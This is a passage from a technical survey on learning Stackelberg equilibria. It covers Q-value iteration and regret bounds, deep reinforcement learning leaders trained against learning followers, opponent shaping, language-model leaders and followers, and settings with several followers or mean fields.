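Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give a bound for games outside these classes. As in Könönen's version, the leader chooses a single action and the follower sees it. Rewards and initial table entries lie between −1 and 1. After k sweeps, the largest error in the leader's table is at most

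6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ),

and a similar bound holds for the follower. The first term vanishes as learning continues, but the second stays.

The slack ε comes from the assumption that, at the pair of actions the algorithm selects, a change in the other player's action alone lowers a player's value by at most ε. This must hold in every state, during every sweep and at the fixed point. A small ε therefore means that neither player can lose much if the other departs from the selected pair, which rules out many games in which commitment is useful.

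Jeong and Lee prove that some ε always satisfies the condition by taking ε of at least 2/(1 − γ). But every table entry lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so two entries cannot differ by more than 2/(1 − γ). The permanent term is smaller than this limit only if ε is below 2/3. With γ = 0.8, the proof guarantees only an ε of 10, which makes the permanent term 150, although no error can exceed 10. In the 2×2 game, with payoffs divided by 3 to fit the required range, the leader gets 2/3 at (D, R) and would get 0 if the follower switched to L. This makes ε at least 2/3, so the bound is no tighter than the 2/(1 − γ) limit that already holds for any two entries.

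The experiment uses a one-state game with γ = 0.8. Its rewards require a slack of at least 0.5, which gives the error bound a permanent term of 7.5. The measured error shrank geometrically and stayed below the bound. However, a one-state game doesn't test the difficult case, because after one sweep the follower's table equals its rewards plus a constant, so its preferences are already correct and can't change again.

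The bound also measures the distance to a fixed point of the updates. It doesn't measure how much the leader could gain by committing to its behaviour in later states. Jeong and Lee assume that a fixed point exists, but acknowledge that the updates can end in a cycle when suitable conditions don't hold.

### Regret bounds when both players learn

A table of action values is impractical if the game has millions of states. *Provably Efficient Model-free RL in Leader-Follower MDP with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, 2023) instead assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and actions. Each episode lasts H steps, and each player tries to maximize its total reward over all of them. The follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. Neither player knows the rewards in advance, but each observes both players' rewards as they occur.

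The algorithm fits both players' action values to past data by least squares and adds a bonus for combinations of features it has rarely seen. Both players then choose actions with a logit rule instead of always taking the best one. If they always took the best action, a slight change in one player's estimates could greatly change the other's value, and the proof would fail for the same reason as the contraction argument. The logit rule limits how fast the action probabilities change with the estimates. Its sharpness increases with the planned number of episodes, so the players lose little by not always taking the best action.

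Over T total steps, each player's regret grows as √(d³H³T) up to logarithmic factors, the same order as for a single agent. But the leader's regret compares its strategy with the best response to the follower's current strategy, a weaker benchmark than the best commitment.

*Decentralized Online Learning of Stackelberg Equilibrium in General-Sum Leader-Controller Markov Games* (Guo, Parada and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two friends choosing between a baseball game and a shop. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite place, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they don't meet. The leader prefers the shop, but the follower goes to the baseball game whatever the leader does. The leader's best reply is to go there too, for a payoff of 1. Both players then have zero regret by Ghosh's definition, but the leader's Stackelberg payoff is 2, because a follower that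 responded to its choice would join it at the shop.

Ghosh's guarantee is for a coarse correlated Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the players jointly pick one past episode at random and use their strategies from it. Getting within ε of this equilibrium takes about d³H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps per episode. With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about a billion episodes. In zero-sum games, this equilibrium coincides with the Stackelberg equilibrium. For other games, Ghosh outlines a method that explores first and optimises afterwards.

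Guo and colleagues use Stackelberg regret, which compares the leader's performance with that of its best strategy against a best-responding follower. They study games in which only the leader's actions affect the next state. The follower can therefore treat each combination of state and leader action as a separate bandit problem and learn which reply has the lowest average loss. The leader shifts probability towards actions with good estimated long-run values, but keeps every action's probability above a minimum of order T^(−1/4), where T is the number of episodes. Otherwise, the follower might never learn its best reply to some of the leader's actions.

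The paper assumes that each best reply is unique and proves that Stackelberg regret grows as T^(3/4). Average regret per episode therefore falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many episodes. The regret is based on what the leader's strategies would earn against a fully trained follower, so it excludes what the leader loses while the follower is still learning.

### Recognising a cycle and getting out of it

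In exact value iteration, the largest change should eventually shrink by a factor of about γ per sweep. If it stops shrinking, the experimenter should look for a state where the follower's preferred action keeps switching. In the entry-state game, w keeps changing by 1.5, 0.5 and 2. If the follower is myopic or only the leader affects the transitions, exact value iteration can't cycle in this way, so a cycle points to a programming error.

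A small learning rate can hide the switching in the leader's strategy. In the entry-state game, once the final state's values have settled, only the table entries for accommodating and staying keep changing. With α = 0.1, both players' entries end up within about 0.2 of 1, which looks like convergence with a little noise, but the leader's recommended strategy still switches between always accommodating and always punishing. Lowering α makes the fluctuations smaller but doesn't stop the switching, so the experimenter has to log the strategies as well as the values.

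The simplest remedy is to freeze each strategy in the cycle, compute the follower's true best response to it and keep the strategy that earns the leader the most. Here, always accommodating earns 0 and always punishing earns 1. The average of the strategies is also worth testing. Over the three sweeps, the leader punishes a third of the time on average, which by luck is the best stationary strategy and earns 2. With a leader discount factor of 0.4, the cycle takes four sweeps and the leader punishes only a quarter of the time on average. If the leader plays that average, the follower stays and the leader earns 0.12 instead of the possible 1.33.

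Smoothing the follower's response can also stop a cycle, but it may lead to a poor strategy. Suppose the final state's values stay at 4 and 0, and the follower uses a logit response in the entry state. With sharpness k = 1, the estimates settle at about 1.45 for the leader and 1.52 for the follower, and the leader always accommodates. Against an exact best response, that strategy earns 0. With k = 10, the estimates still cycle.

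If none of these strategies is good enough, the leader can optimise its whole stationary strategy directly, with the mixed-integer program for a small game or a gradient method for a larger one. It can also add memory to the state. If the entry state records whether the follower has been there before, the leader can accommodate on the first visit and punish a third of the time on later visits. The follower then leaves at once under the tie rule, and the leader earns 3, more than any stationary strategy earns in the original game.

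## Training a leader by deep reinforcement learning against responding followers

The Q-learning methods of the previous section need a table entry for every state and pair of actions, and a video game has too many possible screens for that. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that turns what the leader observes into probabilities for its actions. Training uses the nested loop from the first section. The followers train against a fixed leader until they stop improving, and the algorithm then updates the leader's network using the reward the leader earns against them.

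Each pass evaluates only one leader strategy and requires training a set of followers, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Gerstgrasser and Parkes worked out which of these still lead to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Two conditions on the loop

If the followers reach their best response to every leader strategy, and the leader's score is its reward against that response, then the highest-scoring leader strategy and the followers' response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the highest-scoring strategy.

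According to Gerstgrasser and Parkes, two earlier systems each break one of the conditions. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy where four or ten agents gather resources, trade and build houses. The planner and the agents learn at the same time, so the agents may not have reached a best response to the current taxes when the planner changes them, and the guarantee no longer holds. To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues exposed the agents to highly random taxes before letting the planner optimise. In a one-step economy, the planner's taxes still closely matched a known optimal formula. In a more complex economy with four agents, its taxes raised a weighted average of the agents' welfare by 8% over that formula.

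In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) let a follower take 50 learning steps against a fixed leader and added up the leader's reward over all 50. They chose to count the reward earned while the follower was still learning because institutions deal with people who are still adapting. They also trained a leader to divide a common fund among four players and tested it with 236 groups of people over ten rounds. This leader outperformed the standard division rules they compared it with.

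Rewarding the leader during the follower's learning can change which strategy is best. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a game where two players try to meet at A or B. Meeting at A gives the leader a reward of 2 and the follower 0.001, while meeting at B gives the leader 1 and the follower 2. If the leader commits to A, the follower's best response is A, but it learns this slowly because it gains so little. The follower had ten rounds of Q-learning before the final round. When only the final round counted toward the leader's reward, the leader learned to choose A in all 25 runs. When the learning rounds counted too, it learned to choose A in only 5 runs, and in none when the leader also received a penalty of 5 for a failed meeting.

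### A threat the leader never has to carry out

The two conditions would allow a follower that switches to its best response the moment the leader changes its strategy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that a leader trained against such a follower can fail to learn its best strategy. No choice of learning rate or exploration settings prevents this failure in Q-learning or in policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely if high rewards followed them.

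Their example is a variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the leader's payoff listed first:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

Each player sees the other's previous action, so the state can record it. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the follower's last action, is therefore a stationary strategy here. Against it, the follower does best by always cooperating, which gives the leader 0 per round, its highest possible payoff. The leader has four ways to respond to the follower's last action:

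| After cooperation | After defection | Follower's best response | Leader's experience after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Always defect | Cooperating earns −2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Always cooperate | None, because the follower never defects |
| Defect | Cooperate | Always defect | Cooperating earns −2 |
| Defect | Defect | Always defect | Defecting earns −3 |

Everything the leader experiences after a defection suggests that it should cooperate, so it learns to drop its threat, and the follower starts defecting. Occasional random actions don't help, because the follower responds to the leader's overall strategy. A single random act of retaliation lowers the leader's reward by 1 without changing the follower's behaviour.

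The problem comes from learning about each action separately. Evolution strategies avoid it by making random changes to the whole strategy and favouring those that raise the total reward. In an experiment on this game, they learned successfully where standard reinforcement learning failed.

### Making the follower's queries part of the episode

A leader trained by reinforcement learning can also succeed if each episode includes the process by which the follower works out its response. The episode has two phases. In the response phase, the follower's algorithm queries the leader's strategy in various situations, and the leader earns no reward for its answers. In the reward phase, the follower's strategy is fixed and the two play the game. If the follower is also a reinforcement learner, the queries are the situations that come up in its practice games.

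In the prisoner's dilemma, one query gives the leader the observation that the follower has just defected. If the leader answers by defecting, the follower may cooperate throughout the game that follows. The leader can then learn that its answer led to a high reward, even though it never has to retaliate during the game.

Brero and co-authors introduced this construction for learning followers and called it the Stackelberg POMDP. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state, and here the hidden part includes the follower's learning state. Gerstgrasser and Parkes extended the construction to any follower algorithm that needs only the leader's answers to queries.

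Gerstgrasser and colleagues combine and extend both lines of work. Their version also allows followers that don't reach a best response, such as sellers that stop learning after a fixed number of rounds. The best strategy in the POMDP is then the best commitment against followers that learn in that way, but this commitment may not be a Stackelberg equilibrium in the usual sense.

A one-query game shows why the leader has to learn from its answers to the follower's queries. The leader plays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The follower queries it once and copies the answer, b. In the reward phase, the leader draws a new action, a, and gets 2b − a. Its average payoff is 2p − p = p, so it should always play 1. But if it learns only from the reward phase, where b is already fixed, playing 1 just reduces its payoff by 1, so it lowers p.

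In the total derivative from the gradient section, raising p has a direct effect of −1 and an effect of +2 through the follower. Ordinary policy gradient captures both effects without second derivatives if it includes the answer to the query. After 1,000 updates, p averaged 0.989 for leaders that learned from both phases and 0.011 for those that learned only from the reward phase.

The leader must follow the same strategy in the query phase and the real game. Otherwise, it can answer queries as if it played tit-for-tat and then defect in the real game. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in a five-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Leaders that could tell the two phases apart earned 0 per round by misleading the follower. The others earned −0.8, which is what a leader gets by defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-tat. A step counter or a memory that carries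 over between phases can also reveal the current phase, so the experimenter must exclude both from the leader's input.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that both players in a meeting game can get stuck at the follower's preferred outcome if each follower starts from what the previous one learned, as in the two-step-size methods. Restarting the follower in each episode avoids this but takes longer.

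### How many queries a mixed strategy needs

Suppose the follower in the 2×2 game queries the leader once and best-responds to the action it sees. The follower then plays L with probability p, so the leader's average payoff is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The leader learns to play D every time and gets 2, although the best mixed commitment would earn 2.5. As shown earlier, if the follower queries the leader 100 times instead, the leader can earn about 2.37 by mixing.

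The leader can reach 2.5 if its network outputs p itself as the answer to the query and the game then draws the action. If a single action is good enough, the leader can instead reuse its first answer for each situation throughout the episode. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do this in their marketplace and sales experiments to reduce the number of queries, but they note that it may lower the best payoff the leader can achieve.

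### Training the follower in advance

Gerstgrasser and Parkes train one follower to respond to many leader strategies, so they don't have to retrain it for each one. The follower's input also includes the leader's answers to a fixed set of queries. During pre-training, the follower faces a different random leader strategy in each episode and learns how its response should depend on the answers. They then freeze the follower and train the leader against it, with the same queries at the start of every episode.

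They tested this in 2023 on 12 symmetric 2×2 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt. Each episode lasted ten steps, and the players remembered their previous pair of actions. This gives five states, the start and the four possible action pairs, so five queries cover them all. The leader reached or nearly reached its best possible payoff in all 12 games.

| Method | Environment steps |
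|---|---|
| Pre-trained follower | About 50,000, including pre-training |
| Follower that learns by Q-learning in every episode | At least 500,000; in most of the harder games, still short of the optimum after 2 million |
| Evolutionary version of the Good Shepherd | 1.28 billion |

The last figure comes from 10,000 leader updates, each of which tests 256 variants of the leader over 50 follower learning steps and ten game steps. It covers the whole training run, and Balaguer and colleagues did not publish learning curves, so their method may have converged much earlier. The games are also so small that an experimenter could try every strategy for a leader that doesn't mix, since two actions in each of five states give only 32.

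In larger games, the follower may not learn enough about the leader's strategy from a few queries. It may also respond badly to strategies unlike those in its pre-training, and the leader can learn to exploit those mistakes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues develop the method for only one follower and leave several interacting followers to future work.

### Trading bullets in an Atari game

In 2023, Gerstgrasser and Parkes also tried the method on *Space Invaders*, an Atari game in which players shoot descending aliens. They gave all the bullets to one player, who could use them or sell them to the other. A hit was worth 0.1 to the seller and 1 to the buyer, so both could gain from trade. Whichever player led took nearly all the gains. The seller, when it led, charged almost as much as a bullet was worth to the buyer, while the buyer refused to pay much more than a bullet was worth to the seller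 when it led.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with any price from 0 to 1 and five bullets per episode. They trained 25 leaders in each role for about 2 million steps each. Every leader started with an offer of 0.5.

| | Seller leads | Buyer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 0.656 | 0.235 |
| Seller's payoff | 3.281 | 1.173 |
| Buyer's payoff | 1.019 | 2.425 |

The seller's payoffs are close to what it would get from selling all five bullets at those prices. All 25 leaders in a role faced the same pre-trained follower, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different follower. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also don't show that the buyer's response is the best possible.

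### Sellers and buyers that learn

In another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the leader is an online marketplace. Two sellers set prices by Q-learning, which can lead them to keep prices high without agreeing to. The marketplace commits to a rule that decides, from the posted prices, which sellers customers can see. Its goal is to maximise consumer surplus, the value customers get from their options minus what they pay. It isn't told whether the sellers' unit cost is 1.0 or 1.5.

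| Marketplace's rule | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.464 |
| Best fixed price cap, 1.55 | 0.643 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Hand-designed rule that rewards undercutting within limits | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.743 |

Twenty runs beat the fixed cap, but the other five ended well below it and pulled the average score below that of the hand-designed rule. The best learned rule scored 0.755. When the cost was low, it led the sellers to a price of about 1.31 in all 25 tests, while the hand-designed rule did so in 20. The two rules differ only in how they treat unequal prices, and this difference affects what the sellers learn while they explore. The learned rule's advantage may depend on the sellers' learning algorithm, and the experiment tested only one.

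The same paper considers a seller with one item and two possible buyers. The seller, who is the leader, wants the item to go to the buyer who values it more, but has to make one offer at a time. In the simplest case, the best sequence of offers gives the item to a buyer who values it at 0.380 on average. If each buyer can first send one of two messages, the average can rise to 0.440, the most possible even if the seller knows both values. The buyers chose their messages with a no-regret algorithm, and the seller reached 0.440 in all 25 runs. In a harder version with six possible values per buyer, no run reached the maximum of 0.694. The best strategies found in each run averaged 0.684, compared with 0.650 for the best offers without messages.

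### How opponent shaping differs

Opponent shaping also trains an agent to influence how others learn. Gerstgrasser and Parkes explain that it lets the other agents learn only a little between updates because it aims to predict and exploit their learning. A Stackelberg method instead looks for a strategy that still works however much the others adapt.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two main approaches to opponent shaping. LOLA includes the opponent's next learning step in the agent's update, so it needs to know how the opponent learns. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole learning process as a longer game and learns by trial and error how to influence it.

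Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the second approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy of the model, the shaper, played five episodes of 20 rounds against another copy, the opponent. The opponent updated its weights after each episode, while the shaper updated only after all five, using its total reward from the 100 rounds. The shaper's input included how often each outcome had occurred so far, so it could change its behaviour as the opponent learned.

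Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The shapers steered their opponents into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so a Stackelberg leader can't earn more than the value of the game against a follower that best-responds. The shaper earns more there by exploiting the way its opponent learns, as the leaders in an earlier section do with mean-based followers.

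*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a simpler method, Advantage Alignment, that adds one term to the usual policy gradient. This term makes the agent more likely to help another player if the agent's earlier actions turned out better than expected, and more likely to harm that player if those earlier actions turned out worse.

### Language models as leaders and followers

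*Large Legislative Models* (2024) uses a follower oracle to define economic policymaking as a Stackelberg game. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a Stackelberg tax game with one language model as the planner and up to 100 as workers. Every role uses Llama 3.1 8B, and each worker has its own biography. The models' weights stay fixed, and the agents adapt by reading records of earlier results in their prompts. The planner can change taxes only at the start of each simulated tax year, so a longer year gives the workers more time to respond.

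| Steps per tax year | Share of the benchmark welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The workers' utility stopped changing about 120 steps after a tax change, which fits the lack of improvement beyond 128 steps. The runs lasted about 23 to 47 tax years. Those with the shortest years had about 38, so a lack of attempts by the planner doesn't explain their poor results.

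In a test with seven tax brackets, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule. Karten and colleagues then searched for improvements, starting from the planner's solution, and reached a gain of 114%. A search from a different starting point might find even better taxes.

Other systems change the models' weights. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leader writes a response to a prompt, and the follower sees it and tries to write one that people would prefer. The leader therefore looks for a response that is hard to improve on. Since the follower sees the response itself, the leader can't gain by randomizing.

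*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains a leader and a follower from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a payoff based on how much five preference models disagree. The follower's learning rate is 2.5 times the leader's, which gives the follower more chance to adapt, but the two-step-size theory requires the ratio of the leader's rate to the follower's to shrink to zero.

In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), the leader is a bandit algorithm that chooses instructions, and the followers are language models trained on comparisons of their responses. The leader and followers take turns updating, which the paper describes as an approximation to the equilibrium. *CoNav-UAV* (2026) also alternates updates, in a drone navigation system where a vision-language model directs a second large model. Its leader can't differentiate the second model's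 best response or obtain it by a query. When updates alternate, the follower may not finish adapting before the leader changes again, so these systems lack the full loop's guarantee.

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) first learns a model of how the follower responds to different signals, then optimises the leader against that model. It also tracks the follower's regret, which is how much more the follower could earn with a better response. According to the paper, however, the leader's actual payoff can still differ from its payoff against a best response, as it does in the 2×2 game when the follower makes a small mistake near its switching point.

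## Several followers who reach an equilibrium among themselves

A leader with one follower only has to predict that follower's best response. When there are several followers, each leader strategy creates a game among them, in which each follower's best action depends on what the others do. The leader has to predict the outcome of that game, so the follower oracle in the training loop has to return an equilibrium.

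A Stackelberg-Nash equilibrium pairs a leader strategy with a Nash equilibrium of the game that strategy creates among the followers. The leader cannot earn more by switching to another strategy, given that the followers would respond to the new strategy with an equilibrium too. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds the favourable tie rule, under which followers whose game has several equilibria play the one the leader prefers.

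That rule is a much stronger assumption with several followers than with one. A single follower that is indifferent between two responses loses nothing by choosing the one the leader prefers. But with several followers, the leader's favourite equilibrium may not be good for them, as Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) point out in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*.

### One commitment, two equilibria

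Suppose two followers play the 2×2 game against the same leader, and each gets a bonus of 0.5 if they choose the same action. If the leader plays U with probability p, the followers expect:

| | Follower 2 plays L | Follower 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Follower 1 plays L | p + 0.5, p + 0.5 | p, 1 − p |
| Follower 1 plays R | 1 − p, p | 1.5 − p, 1.5 − p |

The leader gets the average of its payoffs against the two followers, which is p if both play L, 1 + p if they differ and 2 + p if both play R.

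Both followers playing R is an equilibrium if neither gains by switching to L alone, which requires 1.5 − p ≥ p, or p ≤ 0.75. Both playing L is an equilibrium if p + 0.5 ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 0.25. Between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the game has both equilibria. It also has a mixed equilibrium, but followers who adjust their play move away from it after any small disturbance.

| Probability of U | Followers' stable equilibria | Leader's best case | Leader's worst case |
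|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Both R | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | Both R or both L | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | Both R or both L | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | Both R or both L | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.76 | Both L | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | Both L | 1 | 1 |

Under the favourable rule, the leader commits to 0.75 and gets 2.75, more than the 2.5 it can get from a single follower, because the bonus keeps the followers playing R up to a higher probability. Under the unfavourable rule, the leader has to stay below 0.25, since at exactly 0.25 the followers may both play L. Its payoff can therefore approach 2.25 but not reach it. If the followers always choose the equilibrium they both prefer, they switch from R to L at 0.5, and the leader gets about 2.5.

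A leader that trains only against followers who play R will therefore commit to p of about 0.75. If it then meets followers who have settled on L, it gets a payoff of 0.75 when it could have secured nearly 2.25. A leader also does badly if it starts at p = 0.5 against followers settled on L. Its payoff rises with p there, so it moves to p = 1 and gets 1.

The training procedure can determine which equilibrium the leader faces. Suppose each follower keeps its last action until another action gives it a higher payoff. If the leader raises p slowly from 0, the followers stay at R up to p = 0.75. At 0.76 both switch to L, and going back to 0.70 then gives the leader a payoff of 0.70 instead of 2.70. The leader has to lower p below 0.25 to bring them back to R. If the experimenter instead restarts the followers after every leader update, and each begins by expecting the other to choose at random,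 they switch at p = 0.5. The leader therefore learns a different commitment in the two experiments, even though the payoff table is the same.

Li and colleagues give a starker example. The leader has two options, and its payoff is minus the sum of its two followers' payoffs. Under the first option, the followers have one equilibrium that gives them 2 each and another that gives them 3 each. Under the second, one equilibrium gives them 1 each and the other 100 each. A leader that assumes the followers will play the equilibrium it likes best chooses the second option and expects −2. But the followers would rather have 100 each, which leaves the leader with −200. The first option would have guaranteed it at least −6.

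### What learning followers can reach

Followers who learn may not reach a Nash equilibrium at all. Gerstgrasser and Parkes therefore define versions of the Stackelberg equilibrium for two weaker kinds of outcome among the followers:

- In a correlated equilibrium, each follower receives a private recommendation and can't gain by disobeying it. A leader strategy that is best against such responses gives a Stackelberg-CE.
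- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each follower decides before seeing its recommendation whether to obey, and can't gain by committing to one fixed action instead. The corresponding leader solution is a Stackelberg-CCE.

If every follower has almost no regret, the frequencies of their joint actions form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If every follower has almost no swap regret, the frequencies form an approximate correlated equilibrium.

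Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated one, so the weaker concepts can only widen the range of payoffs the leader might get. At p = 0.5 in the example, the followers could both play L on even days and R on odd days. Neither would gain by breaking the pattern, and the leader would average 1.5. The extremes don't change in this example, because a follower's best action is R when p is below 0.25 and L when p is above 0.75, whatever the other follower does.

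Gerstgrasser and Parkes also allow the oracle to return a probability distribution over equilibria, and the leader then maximises its average payoff. Suppose the followers settle on R with a fixed probability w when p is between 0.25 and 0.75. The leader then gets 0.75 + 2w on average at p = 0.75, so it should choose that p only if w is above three quarters. Otherwise it does better with p just below 0.25.

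Learned equilibria are also only approximate. At p = 0.24, a follower at L gains 0.02 by switching to R while the other stays at L, so slow learners may both stay at L for a long time. A cautious leader therefore needs to keep p below 0.25 by some margin δ, which makes the gain from leaving L equal to 2δ.

Approximate equilibria can also lie far from every exact one. In another game by Li and colleagues, the leader can earn 4 by choosing the number 2 when the followers play their only exact equilibrium. But for any ε > 0, the followers can also choose very large numbers from which neither can gain more than ε by changing. The leader then earns about 0 by choosing 2, and about 1 at best. Li and colleagues therefore define the leader's value by its worst case over ε-approximate equilibria, as ε shrinks to zero.

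### Computing the best and worst cases

For a small known game, an experimenter can calculate the range of payoffs the leader could get. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) studies followers who each play a single action. Calculating the favourable case takes one linear program for each combination of follower actions. In the example, the program in which both followers play R maximises 2 + p subject to p ≤ 0.75, which gives 2.75. The program in which both play L gives 1, and the two in which they play different actions have no solution.

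The unfavourable case is much harder, because the leader must make one equilibrium possible and also rule out every worse one. Coniglio and colleagues prove that finding its value is NP-hard with two followers. With three or more, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a polynomial factor of the optimum unless P = NP. They also prove that the leader may have no best strategy, as in the example, and give an algorithm that finds a strategy whose value is within any chosen distance of the limit.

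If the followers can play mixed strategies, the favourable case becomes hard too. *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (2017) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether the leader's best strategy plays a given action with positive probability. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) studies games in which each pair of players plays a separate two-player game and each player adds up its payoffs. The general problem remains hard in these games even with two followers, but the paper identifies two subclasses in which the favourable and unfavourable cases can both be solved in polynomial time for a fixed number of followers.

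### Followers who consider only the current step

In a stochastic game, the followers' equilibrium in one state normally depends on the rewards they expect in later states. Zhong and colleagues remove this dependence by assuming that the followers are myopic. They give the example of a market with an established leader, where new firms may maximise only their current profit if they don't know whether the leader will still exist later.

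In each state, the followers then play a one-shot game whose payoffs depend only on their immediate rewards and the leader's probabilities in that state. As with a single myopic follower, the value of later states can't change the followers' possible responses, so the leader can work backwards from the last step.

Zhong and colleagues assume that everyone's rewards are known and that the transition probabilities are unknown but linear in d known features. One controller chooses the actions of all players during training. Before each episode of H steps, it works backwards through the steps as follows:

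1. Estimate the leader's future value from past episodes by least squares.
2. Add a bonus where the data are sparse. If each combination of state and actions has its own feature, the bonus for a combination tried n times is β/√(n + 1), where β is a constant.
3. In every state, solve the one-step Stackelberg-Nash game, using the leader's estimated values and the followers' immediate rewards.

The bonus makes the value estimates optimistic. Over T total steps, the leader's regret grows as √(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors. Ghosh's bound has the same order, but Zhong and colleagues measure regret against the best commitment, which is a stronger benchmark. With d = H = 10, an episode's total reward lies between −10 and 10, and the average loss falls to 1 per episode after about ten million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve the bound by more than a factor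 of about √(dH), which is 10 here.

If the leader has only a fixed set of K past episodes, the algorithm subtracts the same term instead of adding it. Without the subtraction, the leader might choose a strategy that looks good only because the data contain few examples of it. The loss is on the order of H²√(d³/K), provided the data cover the situations that arise in the Stackelberg-Nash equilibrium, even if they don't cover every other strategy.

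"Optimistic" and "pessimistic" here refer to uncertainty about the transitions. Both algorithms assume that the followers play the leader's favourite equilibrium. A central controller can arrange this, but independent followers may play a different one. The bounds cover the number of samples but not computing time. Linear programs solve step 3 when there is one follower. With several followers the problem is hard, so Zhong and colleagues assume an oracle that solves it. Gerstgrasser and Parkes call the restriction to myopic followers a significant limitation.

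### Gradient methods for several followers

The total derivative extends to several followers, but the Hessian has to include how each follower reacts to the others. Niu and colleagues avoid the Hessian with the penalty method from the section on gradient methods, using a separate penalty term for each follower. In each round, the method runs gradient steps on the followers' game until the followers are close to an equilibrium, then updates the leader and increases the penalty.

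The bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows in proportion to n², where n is the number of followers. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, it is about four million for two followers and 100 million for ten. Nearly all of these evaluations are used to solve the followers' game.

The proof assumes that this game is strongly monotone. Roughly, each follower's own payoff must curve downwards strongly enough to outweigh the followers' effects on one another. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, so the proof doesn't need to specify which one the followers choose. The coordination example fails this condition, because each follower's move towards R makes R more attractive to the other.

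Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026), in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, drop the assumption that the followers have a unique equilibrium. They first show how a gradient method can fail without it, using an example where the followers have a line of equilibria for every leader strategy. The leader's strategy never settles if the followers keep moving between points on that line, and the leader settles on the wrong strategy if it ignores a fixed rule by which the followers select a point.

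Their solution lets the leader choose the selection rule. It adds a small incentive β · φ to every follower's objective, where φ measures how undesirable an outcome is. The followers then have a single equilibrium, which approaches the original game's equilibrium with the lowest φ as β shrinks to zero. The leader reduces β while updating its strategy with a two-query method like that of Maheshwari and colleagues, so it never has to solve the selection problem completely. After K rounds, the average squared gradient is at most on the order of log K/√K.

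Cianchi and colleagues simulated 13 members of an energy community who trade electricity with one another. The manager set the hourly trading prices and used the incentive to favour outcomes with less stress on the grid and more local generation. The manager's cost fell over the run and then levelled off.

The method requires the followers' game to be monotone. Such a game can have several equilibria, but every point between two of them must also be an equilibrium. The method therefore doesn't cover the coordination example, where a vanishing incentive would achieve little. At p = 0.74, if both followers play L, a follower gets 1.24 and would get 0.26 by switching to R alone. The leader would have to pay it more than 0.98 to make that switch.

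### Populations too large to model one by one

With 100 followers and two actions each, the followers have 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions. But if the followers are interchangeable, the leader only needs to know what share of them chooses each action. A Stackelberg mean field game uses this to replace the followers with one representative follower and a distribution, called the mean field, that gives the share of the population in each state. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (2025) treats this game as the limit when the number of followers goes to infinity.

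The followers are in equilibrium when the representative follower's strategy is a best response to the leader and the mean field, and when the population produces that same mean field if everyone uses the strategy.

In *Learning Macroeconomic Policies through Dynamic Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* (2024), the leader is a government that sets economic policy and the followers are the many agents that respond to it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), removing either the leader-follower order or the mean field from this kind of method reduced welfare or made training less stable. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) found very few numerical methods for Stackelberg mean field games.

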